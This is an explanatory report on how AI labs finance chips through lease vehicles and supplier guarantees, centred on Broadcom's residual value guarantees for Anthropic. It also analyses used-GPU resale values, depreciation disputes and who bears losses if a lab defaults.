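xAI, the AI lab founded by Elon Musk, used a vehicle without a supplier's guarantee. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that xAI was close to a $20 billion financing in which a vehicle would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to it for five years. The plan had up to $12.5 billion of debt and about $7.5 billion of equity, including as much as $2 billion from Nvidia. The chips were for Colossus 2, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee.

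The deal Apollo announced in January 2026 was smaller than the $20 billion plan reported the previous October, though accounts of the deal still often cite the $20 billion figure. Apollo's funds led a $3.5 billion financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund run by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. The fund was buying $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 chips, and leasing it to an xAI subsidiary under a "triple-net" lease, in which the tenant pays for maintenance, insurance and taxes as well as rent.

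If the remaining $1.9 billion was equity, it made up 35 percent of the purchase, compared with about 2 percent in Anthropic's first vehicle. The difference is probably due to the missing guarantee. When no chipmaker has promised to cover a shortfall, lenders want the owners to absorb much larger losses before the lenders lose anything. Nvidia is an investor in the vehicle rather than a guarantor, so it can lose the money it has put in, but the lenders cannot ask it for more.

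SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, so its consolidated accounts now include xAI's lease liabilities. They exclude the vehicle's own loan unless SpaceX has to consolidate the vehicle. Antonio Gracias, Valor's founder, was a SpaceX director at the time of the financing, and accountants must consider such ties when deciding who controls a vehicle.

The acquisition does not automatically give lenders a claim on SpaceX. A parent company normally owes its subsidiary's rent only if it signed the lease or guaranteed it. SpaceX could let the subsidiary default, although it would risk losing the chips and would probably pay more for its next loan. SpaceX also has more income to pay the rent than xAI had alone. Some of that income comes from Anthropic, which pays SpaceX for computing under a contract that either side can cancel at short notice, so even this vehicle's lenders may be relying in part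 on a second AI lab.

### The designs compared

| Design | Tenant or customer | Debt | Guarantor | What the lender can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's leasing platforms | AI companies in general | Part of a target of more than $500 billion; agreements not final in August 2026 | Nvidia, for 25 percent of the chips' original value | Rent and chips, with Nvidia's floor under their value |
| PORTS-Pike campus, Ohio | OpenAI | SB Energy's borrowing for land, power and buildings | Nvidia, up to $105 billion, once leases begin | The project's assets and rent, plus Nvidia's payment for a shortfall after OpenAI defaults |
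| Broadcom's plan for OpenAI | OpenAI | About $30 billion, reported as a plan | Depends on the final terms | Depends on the final terms |
| Alphabet-backed data centers | Fluidstack at Lake Mariner | $3.2 billion of bonds at Lake Mariner | Alphabet, up to $43.8 billion across all sites | The project's assets and rent, including what Alphabet pays if the tenant defaults |
| CoreWeave's contract-backed facility | Meta, as a customer | $8.5 billion | Not Meta, which owes only its service fees | Chips and Meta's payments for computing that CoreWeave delivers |
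| xAI chip vehicle | xAI, now owned by SpaceX | $3.5 billion announced; up to $12.5 billion in the reported plan | No chipmaker | Rent and chips, after the owners' equity has taken the first loss |

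## What used AI chips are worth as collateral

A vehicle that loses its tenant needs a new customer for chips that may be several years old. People estimating the value of such chips often confuse how long a chip works, how long its owner takes to depreciate it, what it earns in rent and what it would sell for.

A chip's physical life lasts until it breaks. In accounting, its useful life is how long the owner expects to use it, and the owner spreads the cost over those years as depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which depreciates by $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. The longer estimate raises reported profit but doesn't make the chip more valuable to a buyer. Rental value is what a customer will pay to use the chip, usually per hour. A forced-sale price is what a buyer will pay when the seller cannot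 wait for a better offer. It can be well below the fair value in a company's accounts, because fair value assumes an orderly sale.

### Old chips usually still work

Breakdowns are a fairly small part of the problem. According to *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026), Google Cloud shut down its last P100s, an early Nvidia AI chip, in September 2026 after about nine years, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight. Chip failure was not the reason in either case.

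Some writers, including McNulty (2026) in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, put the failure rate of modern AI chips at about 9 percent a year. The figure comes from a 54-day Meta training run on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, which had 220 interruptions from faulty chips or memory. Zeoli points out that most memory errors need only a restart. Operators of Delta, a US academic cluster, replaced 0.36 percent of its A100s and 0.82 percent of its H100s a year, although the H100 figure works out to only two cards.

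A chip can still work but have no customers. The credit rating agency KBRA (2026) mainly asks whether customers would keep using the capacity at an attractive price after the first contract ends. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a data center with limited power may earn more by replacing working chips with new ones.

### Rents rose when the market expected them to fall

The price of a one-year rental contract for Nvidia's H100 rose from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, even though the chip dates from 2022 and the next generation, Blackwell, had arrived in volume. Some customers renewed at the rate they had first agreed two or three years earlier. Prices rose partly because of demand from AI labs and partly because a jump in memory prices made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned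 purchases.

SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month. It also helps AI labs find chips to rent, which gives it access to unpublished prices and a commercial interest in the market. Most large rentals are private contracts, and their prices can differ considerably from advertised ones. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. A lender who relied on the advertised rate would have overestimated the rent by 29 percent.

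Older chips can earn more rent than before while falling further behind newer ones. The B200, a Blackwell chip, came to market in September 2025 at a higher rent than the older H200. The gap shrank to $0.28 an hour by November, then widened to $1.80 by mid-2026, according to the technology investor Tunguz, who interprets the wider gap as a sign of depreciation. If supply catches up with demand, customers will probably give up the older chips first.

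Even an accurate rental price is not enough to determine what a used chip would sell for, because a buyer has to estimate several years of future rent and subtract the cost of power, space and staff. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly indexes for the A100, H100 and B200 that combine cloud providers' prices with contract surveys, but these track only the current price of an hour of computing.

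### Resale prices fall slowly at first, then quickly

*DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper about running AI models on discarded chips, reports prices from eBay listings. By March 2026, a V100 with 16 gigabytes of memory sold for about $60, down 99.4 percent since its release in May 2018. An A100 with 40 gigabytes, released in May 2020, sold for $1,900, down 84.2 percent. The paper finds that chips lose value faster as they age.

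On average, the V100 lost about 48 percent of its remaining value each year and the A100 about 27 percent. Software may explain some of the V100's fall. In August 2025, according to Zeoli, Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from CUDA, its main programming software, making the chip harder to use for new work.

The A100 also gives a rough test of Nvidia's promise that leased chips will keep 25 percent of their original value. If its value fell at a steady 27 percent a year, the A100 reached that level about 4.4 years after release. If the decline sped up over time, it reached 25 percent later, but before March 2026, when it was 5.8 years old. On this evidence, the 25 percent Nvidia promises is close to what a chip might sell for at the end of a five-year lease in an ordinary market.

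However, eBay buyers buy a few cards at a time and can put them into machines they already own. A lender to a chip vehicle would be selling thousands of racks at once, to buyers who need somewhere to run them.

### The dispute over useful lives

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have all lengthened the accounting lives of their servers in recent years, typically from three or four years to five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). In early 2025, Amazon cut the life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development, while Meta extended the life of most of its servers and network equipment to five and a half years.

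Michael Burry, an investor who bet against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, calls the longer useful lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimates that the industry will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. The H100 contracts that customers renewed at their original rates support Nadella's argument.

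Cooper is not persuaded by the accusation of fraud. Two companies can reasonably assign the same server different useful lives if they plan to replace it at different times, and one that plans to sell early should subtract the expected sale price before calculating depreciation. A company that chooses too long a life still has to report the cost eventually. Amazon recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges on equipment it retired early.

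The A100 prices give each side some support, because a six-year life can be cautious for a company that buys a chip early and too long for one that buys it late. On a six-year schedule, an A100 bought at release would have had about 3 percent of its cost left on the books in March 2026, when it could sell for 16 percent of that cost. But companies keep buying a chip for years after its release, and an A100 bought for the same price in May 2022 would still have had 36 percent of its cost on the books, more than twice its resale value.

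Even if six years is the right average life, companies may report too little expense in the early years. Zeoli argues that chips earn most of their money early and that no hyperscaler's depreciation schedule reflects this. Cooper puts more of the blame on accounting rules. US rules don't require companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, so a company can spread a short-lived component's cost over a longer life. When a company shortens its estimate of an asset's life, it leaves past profits unchanged and charges the remaining cost to future years. If, after three years, it cut the estimated life of $10 billion of servers from six years to five, annual depreciation would rise from $1.67 billion to $2.5 billion.

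These arguments make a reasonable case that current reported profits are too high, but they don't show that anyone lied. They also matter less to a chip lender than to a shareholder, because the chips' resale price matters most to a lender whose tenant has defaulted. That price can be well below book value. Under US accounting rules, a company writes equipment down only if the undiscounted cash it expects from using and selling the equipment is less than the book value. Chips with a book value of $6 billion that are expected to bring in $6.5 billion would not be written down, even if a buyer would pay only $3 billion for them. Rajgopal calls a large gap of this kind a warning sign.

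### Who could take over a gigawatt of TPUs?

Many cloud companies, AI labs and universities use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia told Reuters that its computing is "productive, durable and fungible", which implies that one customer's chips can do another's work. TPUs are harder to transfer. Programs written for Nvidia's CUDA platform do not run on them, so a new user has to adapt its software to Google's tools. For most of the TPU's history, Google kept the chips in its own data centers and rented out their use, so a resale market has had much less time to develop. The V100 and A100 prices are therefore a weak guide to TPU resale prices.

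Google is the most obvious buyer. It develops TPUs with Broadcom, runs its own models on them and rents them to cloud customers. Other labs that already use TPUs could take smaller blocks. Anthropic might want some of the racks back at a lower rent, since its software already runs on them. But very few companies could use a whole gigawatt at short notice, so Google might not have to offer much.

If Anthropic defaults on its leases with the $35 billion vehicle, Broadcom can take over the leases or have the racks sold, according to Epoch AI. Taking over the leases would give Broadcom more time to find a user, but it would have to pay rent in the meantime.

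The racks can be moved, but moving them could be expensive. A new site would need about a gigawatt of available power, suitable cooling and fast network connections. If the racks are worth $20 billion and lose value at the A100's average rate of 27 percent a year, a six-month move would cost about $2.9 billion in lost value, plus transport and installation.

Leaving the racks in place requires agreements that the chip vehicle may not have. Its lenders have a claim on the racks, but no right to the space or electricity in Fluidstack's data centers, where Anthropic is installing them. According to Epoch AI, Google could take over the lease at Lake Mariner, where it backs Fluidstack's rent, if Fluidstack defaulted. Google, already the most likely buyer of the chips, might then also control the space. It would have a reason to keep the chips running, because it would owe rent even on an empty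 building, but other bidders would have to negotiate with it.

Lenders can prepare for this by signing agreements directly with the site owner and main suppliers before they release any money. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner recommends that lenders secure the right to transfer important contracts, make up a tenant's missed payments, bring in another operator, and access software and data. A buyer of TPUs would probably also need Google to keep supporting the software that makes the chips usable.

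Lenders that take over a cluster of AI chips would need experienced staff to run it. Under a $5 billion loan from June 2025, xAI's lenders can take over Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 chips near Memphis, and rent it to other companies until they recover their money. McNulty questions whether they would want to, because its performance depends on engineers who know which racks overheat and how to work around faults, and those engineers could leave after a default. The failure rate she gives is probably far too high, but even a fault that needs only a restart can interrupt a large job until someone finds it.

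### Shortage prices and a large default

AI chip rents are high in 2026 partly because of demand from the same companies that lenders fear will default. SemiAnalysis lists Anthropic's rapid growth among the causes of the chip shortage and notes that AI labs keep older chips off the market by renewing their contracts. If Anthropic failed, it would stop competing for new capacity, and many of the chips it rents would become available. Lenders would then need to find a new tenant just after the market had lost a major source of demand.

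A chip's sale price can fall by a much larger percentage than its rent, because the buyer's running costs stay the same. Suppose an H100 has two years of useful work left, customers rent it for 8,000 hours a year, power, space and staff cost $0.70 an hour, and a buyer wants a 12 percent annual return. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour, the chip is worth about $22,300. At the October 2025 rent of $1.70, it is worth about $13,500. If the rent fell to $1.20, about half the March level, the chip would be worth about $6,800, which is 70 percent less than at the March rent.

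Other sellers could push the price lower still. Hepp warns in his Chicago Booth article that if several large AI labs default together, many used chips may reach the market at once. Smaller cloud companies would normally be among the buyers, but many of them also borrow against chips, and their lenders would probably become more cautious at the same time.

An AI lab could default while demand for computing is strong. Its models might fall behind or it might lose a lawsuit, and its customers might move to competitors that urgently need more computing. Used Nvidia chips could then sell well. Demand for used TPUs would rise less if those competitors had built their software for Nvidia's chips, so a lender with TPUs as collateral needs to consider which competitor would gain the customers as well as how much computing those customers would use.

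Nvidia hopes lenders will eventually treat chips like aircraft, which leasing companies have financed for decades. McNulty notes that aircraft have certified appraisers, standard maintenance records and an active resale market dating to the 1970s, whereas the H100 rental index she cites began only in 2024. Nvidia thinks its most specialized chips can earn revenue for a decade, but "Wall Street is much more conservative," Tony Trzcinka of Impax Asset Management told Reuters. Three banking sources said Nvidia might have to guarantee all the deals in its leasing program unless payments from investment-grade customers covered the debt.

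## Who bears the loss if a lab stops paying

If Anthropic missed a rent payment, its chips would not go straight to a buyer, because equipment leases normally give the tenant a grace period, often a few days or weeks, to pay late and keep the equipment. If the tenant still hasn't paid by the end of it, the tenant is in default, and the vehicle can end the lease and its lenders can demand full repayment. If the tenant files for bankruptcy first, the vehicle and its lenders have to wait while the tenant decides which leases to keep.

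If the lab stops paying, Broadcom's quarterly report says the company can take over the June vehicle's lease or have the racks sold, and that either step would reduce the most it could owe. Broadcom has promised the junior lenders nothing. The vehicle can keep paying all its lenders if Broadcom takes over the lease and pays the full rent, but the junior lenders could get nothing in a sale.

If the racks are sold, the money first covers the costs of moving and selling them, then repays the senior lenders, then the junior lenders. Equity owners get whatever remains. Broadcom pays if the sale doesn't repay the senior lenders in full.

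### Dividing the sale proceeds

Let S be the senior debt still outstanding, J the junior debt, and V the sale proceeds after costs.

- The guarantor pays the larger of zero and S − V.
- The junior lenders recover the smaller of J and the amount by which V exceeds S. If V is less than S, they recover nothing.
- The equity owners receive anything above S + J.

The June 2026 deal for Anthropic gives a simplified example if we ignore interest and assume that the vehicle borrowed all $34.5 billion on the first day and repays a fifth of it each year. The racks cost $35.3 billion, the total of the debt and equity. If Anthropic defaults after two years, S is $18 billion and J is $2.7 billion.

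| Sale price as a share of cost | Net proceeds (V) | Broadcom pays | Junior lenders lose | Equity owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $21.2 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $0.5 billion |
| 55% | $19.4 billion | Nothing | $1.3 billion | Nothing |
| 40% | $14.1 billion | $3.9 billion | $2.7 billion | Nothing |
| 20% | $7.1 billion | $10.9 billion | $2.7 billion | Nothing |

The senior lenders get their $18 billion in every row, provided Broadcom pays. The junior lenders are repaid in full if the resale price is 59 percent of cost, but lose everything if it falls to 51 percent, a narrow range for a product with so little resale history.

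Ignoring interest makes the junior notes look safer than they are. If the vehicle made equal annual payments covering interest and principal, it would still owe $19.0 billion of senior debt and $2.9 billion of junior debt after two years. At a sale price of 55 percent, the junior lenders would then lose $2.5 billion rather than $1.3 billion. At 40 percent, Broadcom would pay $4.9 billion rather than $3.9 billion.

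The vehicle also draws the real loan in stages. Two years after the first draw, it would have made less than a year of repayments on the money borrowed for the last racks. It would owe more than in the example, but the racks would be newer and should sell for more.

The date of the default matters as much as the price. The table below uses the same simplified loan and the average yearly declines in the resale prices of two Nvidia chips, 27 percent for the A100 and 48 percent for the V100. The calculation at the A100 rate includes an assumed 30 percent discount from the normal market price for a hurried sale.

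| Default after | Senior debt | Sale price that fully repays it | Broadcom pays at the A100 rate, hurried sale | Broadcom pays at the V100 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $24 billion | 68% of cost | $6.0 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 2 years | $18 billion | 51% | $4.8 billion | $8.5 billion |
| 3 years | $12 billion | 34% | $2.4 billion | $7.0 billion |
| 4 years | $6 billion | 17% | Nothing | $3.4 billion |

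At the A100 rate and without the discount for a hurried sale, Broadcom would pay nothing in any year. TPUs could hold their value better or worse than Nvidia's chips, but on these figures Broadcom would owe well below its $29 billion limit for the June vehicle. It would owe the full $29 billion only if Anthropic defaulted when the debt was near its peak and the racks were almost worthless.

### Who wants a high price?

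The parties could disagree about how long to wait for a buyer. The senior lenders want their money soon and have little reason to hold out for more than S. Broadcom wants a price of at least S because it bears any shortfall. Only the junior lenders and the equity owners gain from a price above S.

Suppose Google offers $18 billion for the racks two years into the simplified loan, and other buyers might pay $20 billion in six months. Broadcom and the senior lenders would readily accept Google's offer. The junior lenders would lose the $2 billion that a longer search might have brought them. US law gives them some protection by requiring lenders to sell collateral in a commercially reasonable way. But with so few buyers for a gigawatt of TPUs, they would struggle to prove that a price was too low. Junior lenders also commonly agree to wait before enforcing their own claims.

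Broadcom might prefer to avoid a sale. Selling the racks at a price of 40 percent would cost it $3.9 billion. Taking over the lease would cost at least $20.7 billion in rent over the remaining three years, enough to repay both kinds of debt. That would be cheaper than selling only if Broadcom could rent out the racks for more than $16.8 billion, which might be possible during a chip shortage. Broadcom also has a reason to keep a gigawatt of cheap used TPUs away from customers who might otherwise buy new ones.

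### A guarantee from the tenant and one from the supplier

Meta and Broadcom have both promised to cover a shortfall in asset value, but the two promises protect lenders in different circumstances. Meta could owe money on its Hyperion guarantee even while financially healthy, if it left the campus and the campus had lost value. Broadcom would pay only after Anthropic had defaulted.

The promises also protect different groups. Meta would pay the joint venture that owns the campus, and Beignet's bondholders would receive their share through the venture's owners. Broadcom made its June agreement with an "investor partner" and in October promised support to the vehicle itself, but both deals benefit the senior lenders.

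At Hyperion, Meta is both the tenant and the guarantor. If it went bankrupt, it could stop paying both the rent and the guarantee, and the lenders would have to recover what they could from the campus and from Meta's bankruptcy. Broadcom's guarantee gives Anthropic's lenders a second company to rely on, with its own customers and cash. Hyperion's lenders can accept the weaker arrangement because their tenant is Meta, while Anthropic's lenders had much less reason to rely on the tenant alone.

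Meta, as the tenant, would have nobody to reimburse it. Broadcom could try to recover its payment from Anthropic, since a guarantor that pays a debt can usually take over the creditor's claim. OpenAI has expressly promised to repay Nvidia under the Ohio guarantee. Broadcom mentions no such promise from its customer in its quarterly report, though it doesn't list all its remedies there. Either way, Broadcom, like Nvidia, would be trying to collect from a tenant already short of money.

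The vehicle could still recover some money through its claim against Anthropic for lost rent. US bankruptcy law caps a landlord's claim for future rent on a building, but not a claim for rent on equipment. In the simplified example with a 40 percent sale price, the vehicle is owed $20.7 billion and receives $14.1 billion from the sale, so it could claim about $6.6 billion from Anthropic. If unsecured creditors eventually received 30 cents on the dollar, an invented figure, the claim would bring in about $2 billion. Broadcom would probably try to take the senior lenders' place in the repayment order and collect this money before the junior lenders.

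Broadcom also has ways to prevent a default that a guarantor with no other ties to the tenant would not. It could accept notes for some equipment fees, or renegotiate what Anthropic owes it, leaving Anthropic more cash for rent. This could help Anthropic through a temporary cash shortage, but if Anthropic failed anyway, Broadcom would lose on those notes as well as on the guarantee.

### Are the senior lenders safe?

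In his Chicago Booth article, Stefan Hepp describes the senior notes as a claim on Broadcom's promise and the junior notes as a claim on chips. This captures the difference in credit risk but understates the senior noteholders' protection, because they also have the first claim on the chips. At a 55 percent sale price, the senior lenders in the example recover everything from the sale alone. They lose money only if Anthropic defaults, the racks sell for less than the senior debt, and Broadcom doesn't cover the difference.

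Investors have mostly treated the notes as safe. Both classes of senior notes received private ratings in the middle of the investment-grade range, according to 张's *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单* ("Trading a Guarantee for Orders"). In July, about six weeks after the deal, banks quoted the debt at between 100 and 100.5 cents on the dollar, according to 金融界's *博通(AVGO.US)创纪录350亿美元AI融资落地* (2026) ("Broadcom's Record $35 Billion AI Financing Closes"). So buyers did not demand a discount for the risk that Anthropic and Broadcom would get into trouble together. But the July price is only weak evidence of how the notes would hold up in a severe downturn, since the vehicle had drawn little of its money and Anthropic's revenue was growing fast.

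The interest rate on the senior notes suggests slightly more caution. Before the deal closed, Semafor reported that the debt backed by Broadcom would pay 4.75 to 5 percent, close to Broadcom's own borrowing costs, and that 8.75 to 9 percent was under discussion for the debt without that backing. The A2 notes pay 5.75 percent, at least 0.75 percentage points more than Semafor had reported. The junior notes pay 8.5 percent, but 张 reports that they sold for 98 to 99 cents on the dollar. If the 8.5 percent doesn't already reflect that discount, junior investors earn about 9 percent, roughly the return Semafor had reported.

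Doubts about Broadcom's promise may explain part of that increase. The staged borrowing probably explains some of it too, because investors must keep money available for months before lending it. According to 张, this arrangement reduced the effective return and led some investors to drop out. The reported prices don't show how much each factor contributed.

A guarantor that can afford to pay may still pay late. Epoch AI describes Broadcom's support as conditional and available only after a default. If the senior lenders have to sell the racks before anyone can calculate the shortfall, they could wait months for the rest of their money. Broadcom would have billions of dollars at stake in any dispute over whether the conditions had been met or whether the lenders had sold too cheaply. A fund that needed cash in the meantime might have to sell its notes at a loss, even if Broadcom later paid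 in full.

The senior lenders are therefore well protected against the failure of Anthropic alone. Their main risk is that Anthropic's failure, low chip prices and trouble at Broadcom have the same cause.

### Broadcom has sold a put option

CreditSights, a credit-research firm, has described Broadcom's support as writing a put option. A put gives its holder the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, called the strike price. If the asset is worth less than that, the company that wrote the put bears the difference. Broadcom's payment, the larger of zero and S − V, has this form, with the senior debt as the strike price.

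Two features make Broadcom's option cheaper to provide than an ordinary put. The strike price falls as the vehicle repays its debt, from $30 billion to zero over five years in the simplified example. The holder can also use the option only after Anthropic defaults, so a fall in chip prices alone is not enough.

The comparison helps explain why Broadcom's maximum exposure is a poor estimate of what the guarantee will cost. If Anthropic has a 4 percent chance of defaulting each year, roughly the most that the interest on the junior notes implied, the expected cost is about $0.5 billion at the A100 rate and $1 billion at the V100 rate. Each figure is 4 percent of the payments in the table above, added up over the four years. A chipmaker that expected to earn several billion dollars of profit from the sale would find that trade attractive. According to 张, one institutional investor in Broadcom's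 bonds told reporters that the biggest open issue was how the company would account for the guarantee. The accounting would start from an estimate of this kind, which could put less than a thirtieth of the $29 billion on Broadcom's balance sheet.

Companies that write puts usually make a modest profit and occasionally suffer a very large loss. Even with an expected cost of $1 billion, Broadcom will most likely owe nothing, but it could owe $5 billion or $10 billion in a single year.

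Defenders of the arrangement reply that Broadcom pays only if Anthropic defaults and the racks sell for less than the senior debt. 张 reports that these two conditions give Broadcom some protection, and that its risk falls to zero as the vehicle repays the notes.

Both points are correct for a single vehicle, but requiring both an Anthropic default and a shortfall in the racks' value protects Broadcom less than it seems to. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that Anthropic defaults in a given year, and a 25 percent chance that the racks are worth less than the senior debt. If the two events were unrelated, Broadcom would have a 1 percent chance of paying that year. But Anthropic's failure would push down the price of used chips. If a default raised the chance of a shortfall to 75 percent, Broadcom's chance of paying would be 3 percent. These probabilities are invented, but there is little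 doubt that the link between the two events raises Broadcom's risk.

The falling debt is a better defense, as long as Broadcom doesn't keep issuing new guarantees. If Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of new debt every year, and each vehicle repaid its debt evenly over five years, its total exposure would rise to $90 billion by the fifth year and stay there.

### When the guarantor has the tenant's problem

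The main weakness in Broadcom's guarantees is wrong-way risk. A fall in demand for AI computing could trigger them just as Broadcom's own chip sales were shrinking. The same kind of risk made Enron's Raptors useless when Enron needed them.

Hepp compares Broadcom with the bond insurers that supported structured credit before the 2008 financial crisis. Insurers such as Ambac and MBIA had built their reputations by guaranteeing US city and state bonds, then began guaranteeing mortgage-backed securities. They charged small premiums and held little capital relative to the debts they guaranteed, because they expected few claims. When house prices fell, many of the mortgage securities failed together. The rating agencies removed the insurers' top ratings, which reduced the value of every bond that relied on those ratings, including bonds whose issuers were still paying. Ambac's parent company filed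 for bankruptcy in 2010.

Broadcom has far more income outside its guarantees than a bond insurer had. It reported $10.5 billion of cash from operations in the quarter to May 3, 2026. Its infrastructure software business, which includes VMware, had operating income of $5.6 billion, or 38 percent of the total for its two divisions before unallocated expenses. Large companies use this software to run their computer systems, and most would keep paying for it if an AI lab failed. In an emergency, Broadcom could also suspend its dividend, which totaled $3.1 billion that quarter.

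In other ways Broadcom's position is riskier than a bond insurer's. Its two largest guarantees depend on one tenant, whereas a bond insurer spread its guarantees over thousands of borrowers, although many turned out to depend on the same housing market. Broadcom's ordinary business is also concentrated, with five end customers accounting for about 45 percent of revenue. Quarterly revenue in its chip division, which brings in most of the profit, rose 79 percent in a year, mainly from custom chips and networking for AI.

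The bond insurers' history also shows that senior lenders can lose money before a guarantor fails. If a rating agency downgraded Broadcom, the senior notes would probably lose value even if Anthropic kept paying its rent. Investors who planned to hold the notes to maturity could ignore the price drop, unless their own rules required them to sell.

Wrong-way risk depends on why a lab defaults. If Anthropic lost its customers to a competitor that also bought Broadcom's chips, Broadcom might pay on its guarantees and still have a good year. The risk is greatest in an industry-wide slump, when other labs are also cutting their orders. Lenders should therefore judge their protection by what Broadcom would earn in such a slump, rather than by what it earns now.

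### Broadcom's growing exposure

In March 2026, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was still wary of using the company's balance sheet for these guarantees, according to a person cited by 张 who had spoken with Broadcom executives. He then changed his mind under pressure to match Nvidia's financing. By September, Tan was telling investors that Broadcom was considering "residual value guarantees" for two leading AI labs, as SiliconANGLE reported from the company's earnings call. He described them as contingent liabilities, which Broadcom would have to pay only if a particular event occurred. Amie Thuener, the chief financial officer, said Broadcom was helping the labs "to bridge the gap between their current cash flow" and the large investments they had to make up front.

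Its commitments that depend on Anthropic now have three main parts:

| Commitment | Maximum | What Broadcom could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for the June vehicle | $29 billion | Cash paid to cover a shortfall |
| Guarantee for the October vehicle | About $43.5 billion | Cash paid to cover a shortfall |
| Notes that Anthropic can issue in place of fees | $42 billion | The unpaid notes, or the part a financing partner hasn't bought |

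The maximums total $114.5 billion, but Broadcom is unlikely ever to have that much at risk. The June vehicle will be repaying its debt while the October vehicle is still borrowing, and Anthropic may never use all the notes. Broadcom would also lose less cash on a dollar of unpaid notes than on a dollar of guarantee payments, because it takes the notes instead of cash for equipment sold at a price that includes its profit.

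The October guarantee is larger than the June one, but Broadcom is less likely to have to pay on it because the junior lenders in October accepted a larger share of the first losses. Suppose the October vehicle borrows the full $63 billion to buy equipment and repays it evenly over five years. After two years it would owe senior debt of $26.1 billion, or 41 percent of the equipment's cost, compared with 51 percent for the June vehicle. If the equipment then sold for 45 percent of its cost, Broadcom would owe nothing on the October vehicle and about $2.1 billion on the June one.

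One default could still trigger both guarantees. Suppose Anthropic stops paying when the June vehicle has made two years of repayments and the October vehicle one. If both sets of racks sell for 40 percent of their cost, Broadcom would pay $3.9 billion on the June vehicle and $9.6 billion on the October vehicle, or $13.5 billion in total. At 20 percent of cost, the total would be $33.1 billion. The smaller total is less than four months of Broadcom's operating cash flow at its spring 2026 rate. The larger is more than nine months' worth and well above the $19.6 billion of cash Broadcom held in May, when it also had about $65 billion of debt. Broadcom could probably borrow the difference, but lenders would be assessing it just after its largest computing customer had defaulted.

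The rating agencies have so far expressed mild concern. S&P judged that the June guarantee would slightly weaken Broadcom's credit, according to 张. The article's summary describes this as a cut in S&P's credit assessment, which goes further than the article itself. Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that its risk would increase if it did several such deals in a short period to meet the labs' funding needs, according to KSL.

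Broadcom is doing what that warning describes. It announced the October deal less than five months after the June one, and it has reportedly planned about $30 billion of financing for OpenAI's chips. A guarantee for OpenAI would reduce Broadcom's dependence on Anthropic but would offer little protection in an industry-wide slump, because both labs sell similar services and depend on investors' confidence in AI.

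Bank of America has projected about $370 billion of senior debt from Broadcom's chip financings by mid-2029. The figure is plausible if Broadcom's financing platform meets its 2028 target, which would cost around $700 billion. If senior debt covered 69 to 85 percent of that cost, as in the two Anthropic deals, the vehicles would borrow $480 billion to $600 billion, but they would have repaid a large part of it by mid-2029.

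At the spring 2026 rate, $370 billion is almost nine years of Broadcom's operating cash flow, though the vehicles will borrow that much only if Broadcom sells far more chips than it does today. Profits from those sales would help pay for any guarantees. But Broadcom is paid when it sells the chips and remains responsible for the debt for up to five years afterward. If it spends the profits on dividends, share repurchases or new factories and demand then falls, it will still have to honor the guarantees. A shortfall equal to a fifth of the projected debt would cost it $74 billion.

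## What the leases offer AI labs and what they risk

Leasing lets an AI lab use far more chips than it could buy with its own earnings. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, and about $3.45 billion was left after spending on property and equipment (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). At that rate, Anthropic would have needed about five years to save up for the $35 billion of racks it began installing in mid-2026. It could have bought them with part of the $65 billion it raised from investors in May, but leasing let it keep that money for research, salaries and emergencies.

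Broadcom's support makes the leases cheaper. If the June vehicle had to pay the junior rate of 8.5 percent on all $34.5 billion of its debt, five equal annual payments would be about $8.8 billion each. With the senior $30 billion at 5.75 percent, they would be about $8.2 billion each. The rent can be roughly $540 million a year lower as a result, although Broadcom may recover some of that by charging more for its chips.

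Lenders lend less against an AI lab's promise to pay when no one guarantees it. CoreWeave can borrow up to 90 cents per dollar of a contract with an investment-grade customer, but only 75 cents if the customer is a leading AI lab, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

Leasing also lets a lab sell fewer shares. At Anthropic's November listing price of $83, raising $98 billion for the equipment in both Broadcom vehicles would have meant issuing nearly 1.2 billion new shares, about 8 percent of the company after the sale. Anthropic still agreed to sell $26.0 billion of shares to seven of its suppliers alongside the listing, including $1 billion to Broadcom, according to Cape Fear Advisors' review of the final prospectus.

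### Fixed rent and uncertain revenue

Kahn emphasizes that Anthropic owes much of its rent for years ahead, while its customers can leave at any time. Tully counts $630 billion in seven of Anthropic's computing contracts and finds that $441 billion, or 70 percent, is non-cancelable. Customers' spending has so far risen quickly, but it could also fall quickly. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

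| Anthropic's finances | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion |
| Net loss, third quarter | $23.3 billion |
| Cash, short-term investments and available credit, September 30 | $146.6 billion |
| Commitments due in the following 12 months | $69.8 billion |
| All commitments | $895.4 billion |

Anthropic's net loss came mostly from a non-cash accounting charge, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes that investors could convert into its shares, and the company had to record the increase as a loss.

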